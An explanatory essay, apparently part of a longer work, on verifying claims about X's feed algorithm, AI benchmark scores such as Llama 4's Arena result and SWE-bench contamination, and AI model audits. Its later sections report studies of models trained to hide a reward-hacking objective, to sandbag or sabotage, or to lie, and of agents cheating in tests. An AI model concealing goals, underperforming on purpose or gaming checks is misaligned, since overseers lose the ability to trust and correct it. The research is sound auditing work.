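The Russian trade report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the August release as far more substantial than the earlier ones. But an anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing*, lists several omissions besides the trained weights, including the ads auction and the instructions for the AI that classifies posts. X also replaced several of the thresholds for restricting a post with the dummy value 9.99.

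### How X ranks a post

When someone opens the feed, X's software gathers a few thousand recent posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix finds others elsewhere on the site. The software removes duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. Phoenix then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, report it and so on. The company's own guide, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), gives the formula that turns these estimates into a score:

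Score = sum of (coefficient × predicted probability) over all actions

X's engineers choose the coefficients, which the guide calls "weights". These are separate from the weights inside Phoenix, which are trained on users' past behavior. In the August code, the coefficient is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report.

Suppose the software must choose between a holiday photo and a political argument, and only likes, replies and reports matter. The table shows the scores under two sets of trained weights, whose predictions differ only in how likely a user is to report the argument.

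| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, under both sets | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Argument, under the first set | 10% | 4% | 0.01% | 0.227 |
| Argument, under the second set | 10% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.016 |

The first set puts the argument on top and the second puts the photo on top, although the code and coefficients are identical. If X lowered the coefficient for a reply from 5 to 1, the photo would be on top under the first set too. Someone who has the code but not the trained weights therefore can't tell which post a user will see first.

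The software then adjusts the scores. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, describes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent. Original posts by people who follow the user back get a reply coefficient of 20, four times the usual one. After that, X may hide a post because of a safety label or move it away from an advertisement.

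### What readers learned from the code

The August code gives the journalist a plausible explanation. X applies stricter rules when it recommends a post to strangers than when it shows the post to the author's followers. One of its spam detectors is so broad that it flags many innocent posts. A flagged post can disappear from strangers' feeds while followers still see and like it, which is the pattern she noticed.

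This shows that X has a mechanism that could have reduced her reach, but not that X used it on her. Her posts may have become less interesting to the people Phoenix evaluated them for. X is also testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts in the past month. If she is in the test group, she could use the tool to answer her question, but she would be relying on X to report every label.

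Many readers also misinterpreted the coefficients. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day. The coefficients multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. X's developers say a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large coefficient to have any effect. Readers had the correct numbers and still misunderstood them, so even detailed disclosure doesn't guarantee that outsiders will interpret it correctly.

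Outsiders could interpret at least one rule in the 2023 release more easily. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He explained that the rest was less informative because models learn most of the ranking from users' past behavior, and Twitter had released neither the models nor the data.

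The 2023 code also contained labels marking whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Twitter said it used the labels only for measurement, and soon deleted them. A company might well measure how a change affects well-known users without favoring them, and the published code was too incomplete to show which account was right.

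The newer system is harder to interpret because Phoenix makes more of the decisions. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said the January release gave only a pretense of allowing an audit. The August release addresses part of his criticism because it includes the coefficients. It doesn't address the concern of Mohsen Foroughifar, another researcher quoted in the article, who wanted the training data because a model trained on biased data may remain biased regardless of the rules around it.

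### Whether X runs the published code

Outsiders can't see what is running on X's servers, so X could be using a different program from the one it published, or the same program with other settings. In *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the developer nisalrenuja (2026) found that the May code reads its coefficients while it runs, so X can change them without installing new software. Some settings also depend on which experimental group a user is in, so two people may get different rules on the same day.

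A patient user could catch some discrepancies between the published code and the feed X delivers. According to JOPR, the published code keeps only one branch of any conversation and puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place. If a user regularly saw several branches of one conversation in a single feed, she would have reason to think X was running something else. But she could learn nothing about the coefficients or Phoenix's trained weights from a feed that followed both rules.

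In *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, a user named Zhu ranked posts with the May demonstration model and compared the results with a real feed. The rank correlation was −0.10, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. This suggests that the May release could not pass Musk's acid test. It doesn't show that X published fake code, because the demonstration model is tiny and Zhu used demonstration coefficients.

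In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite third parties to confirm that it matches the code running on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later X had named no auditors and described no procedure, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). No results of such a check appear to be public.

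Publishing Phoenix's trained weights would not be enough either, because outsiders would still need proof that those weights were producing users' feeds. Cryptographic methods might eventually provide that proof. Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese digital minister whom the company invited to help with the release, argues that publishing the running weights alone could help fraudsters and "would not even pin which system was released" (Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*).

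### Experiments that did without the code

Researchers have learned a good deal about X's feed by studying what it shows people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the data for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) in February 2023, before Twitter had released any code. They recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to record the top posts in each person's algorithmic feed and the newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about both sets.

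Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but not its political ones. Each user rated both kinds of post, so differences between users can't explain the result. The study measured what people saw and how they reacted at the time, but did not test whether the feed changed their opinions.

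*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after users switched the algorithm off.

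In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed what users saw in their X feeds without the company's cooperation. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down as the page loaded. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

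These experiments could all have come out differently, so they verify claims about the feed's effects far better than the code does. But the volunteers may not be typical of X's users, and all three experiments took place before X adopted its current Grok-based system. The experiments also can't show why the feed behaved as it did. An engineer at X might have chosen to favor conservative posts, or Phoenix's predecessor might have learned that such posts got more replies.

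### The argument about source code

Years before Twitter first released its code, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argued that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. It is not sufficient because even experts often can't predict what a program will do by reading it, especially if it has learned its rules from data. Readers also can't tell whether the organization used that program for a particular decision. It is not necessary because an organization can use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule it had fixed in advance, without revealing the rule. Publishing the rule may also help people game it.

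X's releases support the claim that code is insufficient, and the three experiments support the claim that researchers can learn about a system's effects without it. But code can reveal rules that are very hard to find by watching a system's behavior. For example, the August code includes the label `FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY`, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. If X did not use the label during an experiment, the researchers would not discover it.

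Code can also help decide between explanations. *A Computational Analysis of Potential Algorithmic Bias on Platform X during the 2024 US Election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from mid-July 2024. X might have secretly boosted his posts, or people may have been more interested in them because Musk had just endorsed Donald Trump, about half an hour after a gunman tried to kill Trump. A complete copy of the code and settings in use that month would show whether X had a special rule for Musk.

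This reply to Kroll and colleagues is persuasive about rules that a company publishes. Twitter had little reason to invent an embarrassing boost for paying subscribers, so its appearance in the published code is good evidence that the company at least built one. A rule's absence from that code is much weaker evidence that the rule doesn't exist, because a company could leave out a rule it wanted to hide.

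### Researchers' access to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, also gives researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Researchers who study risks to society can ask a platform for data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also get internal data.

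To pass the vetting, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security. Detailed rules for this second route took effect in October 2025. The rules list examples of what researchers can request, including the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations and the results of its own tests of new features. Those results could be more useful than the code, because X can compare millions of users with and without a change, while Piccardi and colleagues had to recruit about a thousand.

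The European Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks were deceptive, that its database of advertisements was poor, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process created unnecessary obstacles. X published the code of its new system the following month, but that does not remedy the data-access violation, since the code contains none of the posts or view counts that researchers had asked for.

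The decision did not address whether the recommendation algorithm complies with the law. The Commission has been investigating that separately, and in January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover X's switch to the Grok-based system. The Commission can order a platform to provide access to its algorithms and databases and to explain them.

Researchers who obtain X's internal data will still have to consider whether X has given them everything. They could partly check this by asking volunteers to record their feeds with a browser extension, as Milli and colleagues did, and then looking for the same posts in X's records. Any missing posts would show that the records were incomplete.

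## Evaluation results: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A developer's test score seems easier to check than a feed algorithm, because anyone with access to the model can run the same test. In April 2025, such a check showed that the released version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's new language model, ranked far below the version whose score Meta had advertised.

### How votes become a ranking

The score came from Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, read answers from two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then using the site's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

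The Arena does not simply count wins, since a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their contests. Software finds the set of scores that best fits all the recorded votes, so the Arena can compare models that were never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time.

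The votes measure what visitors like, and a visitor may well prefer a long, friendly answer that contains a mistake to a short, correct one.

### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is the chess rating system that the Arena first used, and LMArena is the organization that runs the site. The score ranked the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the news article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had released the weights of a different version.

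Users soon raised questions, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could read the answers and votes. It also added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported on April 12 that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. It came below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

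In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental version to please human voters, and promised to update its policies. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had correctly labeled this one experimental. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

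Meta's claim about the score may have been literally true, but a reader could easily have taken 1417 as a measurement of the released model because Meta put the number in a sentence about that model's value for money.

Outsiders could correct this impression because they could see the experimental version's answers and because the Arena could run the released weights under the same conditions. The comparison needed nothing from Meta beyond what it had already published.

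The 32nd place may also understate how useful Maverick was for some jobs. The Decoder noted that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic models that many more people used.

### The best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena in the run-up to the launch. They studied two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also recorded about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, along with models' answers about their own identity. They found ten private models from Google, and another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

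Private testing matters because a developer could publish its best score and withdraw the rest. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each receives 3,000 votes against opponents of the same quality. Each should win half its contests, but its actual share will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the Arena's scale. On average, the highest-scoring version will land two standard deviations, or about 13 points, above its true level.

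| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A 13-point lead means winning only about 52 percent of contests, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them.

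LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that these two scores have overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't help LMArena's case much, because a developer that can choose between scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

LMArena has a better reply to the paper's largest estimate, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. It says this number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. The paper also gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, and the same simulation could not produce both figures, because testing more versions can't reduce the expected best score. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the 14 points in the table and more credible as a measure of luck alone.

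Scores for different versions of a model differ by more than chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and I agree, as long as the developer then releases the version that scored highest.

Luck can't plausibly explain Maverick's fall. In the two experiments, neighboring models were about four points apart. If models near the top were spaced similarly, a drop of 30 places would mean a loss of well over 100 points, many times what a developer would gain by picking the luckiest of 27 equally good versions. Most of the gap probably came from real differences in how the two versions of Maverick answered.

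LMArena also argues that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive. If the luckiest version stays on the site and receives another 3,000 votes, its expected excess falls from 13 points to about 6. But newspapers and investors pay most attention at launch, when the excess is largest. LMArena said that in future, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

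The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed privilege of a few companies and observed no academic lab using it. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as the site can handle. Both sides have interests to protect. Several of the researchers, including Singh, work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclosed this and said Cohere had submitted its private versions only for the study.

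Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta but had no access to their final scores, so outsiders don't know whether Meta advertised the best one. The researchers want the Arena to settle such questions by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions.

### When an honest score misleads

Developers can also inflate a score by training a model on the test questions or very similar ones. Researchers call this train-test overlap, and the Transparency Index found in 2025 that no company adequately disclosed it.

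Arena visitors keep asking new questions, which makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers. But developers can collect the questions visitors send to their models and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test with little benefit on other tasks.

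Overlap is a more serious problem for fixed public tests such as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI assembled this set of 500 programming problems in 2024 from real bugs in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its fix satisfies automatic checks hidden from it. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they released new models.

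In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In one, the checks relied on a function name, `get_annotation`, that wasn't in the description, so they rejected correct fixes that didn't use it. In others, the checks covered features that the description had not requested.

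That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the set. If a model could pass these only by luck or by having memorized the answers, it should not have scored much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, and some of that came from memorized answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from the project's later release notes.

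OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

A reader who sees a score of 80 percent can't tell how good the model is, because faulty checks lower the score and remembered answers raise it. But the benchmark is public, so anyone can look up the pylint bug that needed `get_annotation` and see whether OpenAI described it fairly.

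OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some of these had checks so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate is right, at least a tenth of the test consisted of broken tasks that the best model passed.

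The software around a model can also change its score. For programming tests, this software lets the model open files, run commands and try again after an error. Computer scientist Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that Reiter thought might be justifiable but that made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

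The maintainers of SWE-bench avoid this difficulty by running every model with the same simple software (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results may understate what a model can do with the tools its developer sells alongside it.

Finally, an agent may find the answer during the test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, calls this solution contamination and looks for it in records of what agents did. A reader who sees only the final score cannot detect it.

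### What a reader needs to repeat a test

To repeat a reported evaluation, an outsider needs access to the model and the following information:

- The exact version of the model that the developer tested.
- The exact questions, including any that the developer left out, and the rule for scoring answers.
- The wording of the instructions, and settings such as the maximum length of an answer, the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the output.
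- The tools and other software around the model.
- The number of attempts at each question, and whether the score counts the average or the best.

The model's full answers help too, because a reader can mark them again without paying to rerun the test.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose collecting such details in a standard record, which they designed after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The record links each score to the test and scoring rule behind it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests, can trace the number to the model's accuracy on one part of a 500-question version. The record also shows who reported each score and whether different reporters' results agree.

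Unlike a form that every developer must fill in by hand, the system draws most of its information from existing databases. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues used it to examine current reporting:

- For 96.5 percent of the reported combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the result was missing.
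- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers' contained none.
- For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organizations had reported a result, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

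These figures may make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, since a developer could have published a setting that the databases didn't capture. Two scores can also disagree without either being false, as the dispute over o1 illustrates. The rarity of second reports is more worrying, because it means that hardly anyone has publicly checked most of these numbers and that a developer who exaggerated one would seldom face a conflicting result.

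A developer could still invent a score on an Evaluation Card. But this would be riskier if the developer also had to publish the model version, settings and questions, because a competitor could then run the same test.

### Independent retesting

Outsiders can also write new tests instead of repeating the developer's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, contains reports on 78 models and 17 sets of tests. The tests check, for example, whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon and how often it cheats at ordinary tasks. The company says it publishes every result, but it keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

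*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that puts agents through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test can separate it with confidence from Gemini 3.8 Flash but not from models ranked a few places away.

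A developer that said Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly ever cheats would now have to explain these results. The table shows other claims that a retester cannot check.

| Developer's claim | What an outside retest can establish |
|---|---|
| The model scores 80 percent on a public test | Whether it does, if the developer has disclosed the set-up and still offers that version |
| The model does better than a rival | Whether it does on the same questions with the same tools |
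| The model rarely cheats | How often it cheats in the tester's scenarios, though customers' tasks may differ |
| The developer did not train the model on the test | That the claim is false, if the model recites the answers; otherwise very little |
| An earlier version, used only inside the company, passed its safety tests | Nothing, unless the company provides access |
| The developer has reported all its results | Nothing about the results it left out |

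Readers can't rerun private tests either. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and checks, but only Gray Swan and those it trusts can look for similar faults in Gray Swan's scenarios. The company funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal reports. It could let an independent reviewer inspect the scenarios, or publish old ones when it replaces them. The scenarios are also hard to keep private, because testing a model through its developer's service means sending the questions to the developer.

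The best remedy for selective reporting is probably a public register where developers announce each evaluation before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A developer that announced 27 tests and reported one would then have to account for the other 26. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular score would not replace the register, because a developer could publish only genuine scores and still leave out the unfavorable ones.

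## Model weights: an experiment with a hidden objective

Rerunning a developer's tests can expose a false score, but it reveals little about behavior the tests don't cover. A model could do well on every public test and still pursue an aim its users would object to. In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran an experiment called an auditing game to see whether investigators could discover such an aim.

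Marks and colleagues gave a language model a reward-hacking objective: to get high marks from whatever was grading it, even where that conflicted with what its developers wanted. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Marks co-wrote. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed.

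Outsiders usually have black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner and the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or response team that arrives after something has gone wrong.

### What four teams can show

The game showed that people can find a concealed objective if they have enough access. It is much weaker evidence that they can't find one without that access. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. A more skilled or luckier team might have succeeded with only black-box access.

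The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because it combines the two. An investigator with the data can search it for documents that hint at an odd objective without ever opening the weights, while one with the weights can examine the model's activations, retrain it, or feed it text in any format. A company deciding what to show its auditors would want to know which of these kinds of access is most useful, and a count of who succeeded and who failed doesn't show that.

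The experiment also couldn't test whether teams would wrongly accuse a harmless model, because they were all investigating one that did have a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless decoys to a similar game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The investigators had access to the models' internals and 160 person-hours, but they classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of five right, which is slightly worse than guessing.

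Anthropic had better results with an easier task, which was to find models it had trained to sabotage the company but had not trained to hide what they were doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

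Human auditing games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which they could run as often as they liked. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. The behaviors included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

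The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58 percent. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and then, for example, had the target continue plain text or finish a reply that the tool had started.

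The white-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, five of them raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Some tools produced false leads. One altered the model's activations to make its answers more honest, but the answers often described faults the model didn't have.

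The agent had no access to the training data, which may have been a large part of the advantage in the 2025 game and could explain why these results seem to contradict it. The agent was also a fairly weak investigator and often failed to follow up good evidence. In one case, the model was secretly writing code that only handled the test cases. A tool for interpreting activations turned up a relevant clue, the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

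The best black-box tools also need more control than many chat services allow. If a service puts every message into its own chat format, an auditor can't submit raw text or write the first words of the model's reply. Anyone with the weights can do both, so publishing them can help even auditors who don't examine the model's activations.

The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across tools on these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide something from auditors would presumably try to build a model like these.

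### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of access helps. (Ho is the Stanford law professor who reexamined the effects of restaurant grades.) They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from labeled examples to answer one question about another model. They then varied three things:

- Access: at the lowest level the probe saw only the model's outputs. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence in its answer, and then the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output.
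- Data: the number of queries the probe could learn from.
- Computing power: the size of the probe, from about 500 adjustable parameters to 200,000.

They trained a probe 64 times for every combination. None of the levels included the weights or the training data, so even the highest level gave the probe less access than the best-equipped investigators had in the auditing game.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error of the estimates by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

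Access to the model's weights matters little here because an auditor who has seen enough outputs can calculate a fairness gap without knowing how the model produced them.

### A fairness audit without weights

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model approves men and women at the same rate. She sends it a random sample of applications from each group and compares the two approval rates, p₁ and p₂. To estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, she needs this many applications from each group:

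Queries per group = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 0.02²

If both rates are near one half, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, and the answer is about 4,800. If the lender approves a tenth of applicants, the answer is about 1,700. Estimating the gap to within 1 point instead of 2 takes four times as many queries, but she doesn't need the weights for either estimate.

The probes needed far fewer queries, but the researchers had trained them on 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps were known. She has only one lender and doesn't know its true gap.

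If her test applications are unlike those the lender usually receives, she may get a precise estimate of the wrong gap. A dishonest lender could also skew her estimate by treating her applications differently, if it can tell which ones are hers.

### Catching a substituted answer

The second task dealt with that kind of cheating. If the lender's model rejects one of the regulator's test applications, the lender could find a similar application that the model approves and report that answer instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and trained probes to tell real answers from substituted ones.

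The researchers measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Including the model's confidence added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the application that later layers had lost. More queries raised scores up to about 100 per model, but only for probes given more than the answers.

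Nothing worked without access, and even the probes with the most access were far from perfect on average. The benefit of access also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an early version of the experiment, the substituted applications tended to be borderline cases, and the model's unusually low confidence revealed them almost every time. The researchers then made the simulated company choose substitutes with a similar level of model confidence.

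An auditor with the weights could run a much better test than any of these probes. She could put the original application through the model herself and check her result against the one the lender reported. That test would be conclusive, provided the lender had given her the weights it really uses.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each had answered simple true-or-false questions, sometimes after being told to lie. For example, Llama was told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, and replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

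| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the model's word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer and 100 conversations were slightly better than 3,000 conversations without hidden layers. The deeper layers added very little. For Mistral, however, many conversations could make up for the missing layers.

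This probably overstates how much an auditor needs to see inside a model to catch such lies. In this dataset every lie was a false statement and every honest reply was a true one, so someone with an encyclopedia could have told them apart by reading the text alone. The probe had no reference material, and its only information about the text was a compressed count of the words. Access to activations matters more when nobody can check the facts, for instance when a model denies knowing something.

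The probes did badly in such cases. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without further training, on other kinds of lies, such as falsely denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training probes on more examples of the original lies often made them worse at detecting new kinds, probably because they had learned features specific to those examples.

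The researchers conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on each audit's purpose. A company that refuses to reveal activations might offer more queries instead. That exchange would be reasonable in a fairness audit but useless for catching substituted answers, where extra queries did not help the probes that saw only outputs.

The researchers also warn that three tasks can't represent all audits, and that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to a commercial language model. The explanation for the fairness result is more general, because anyone can estimate an average from enough outputs, whatever the model's size.

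### What weights leave out

Some facts about a model, such as where its training data came from, are not in its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading developers, puts training data, source code and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because even complete white-box access doesn't include them.

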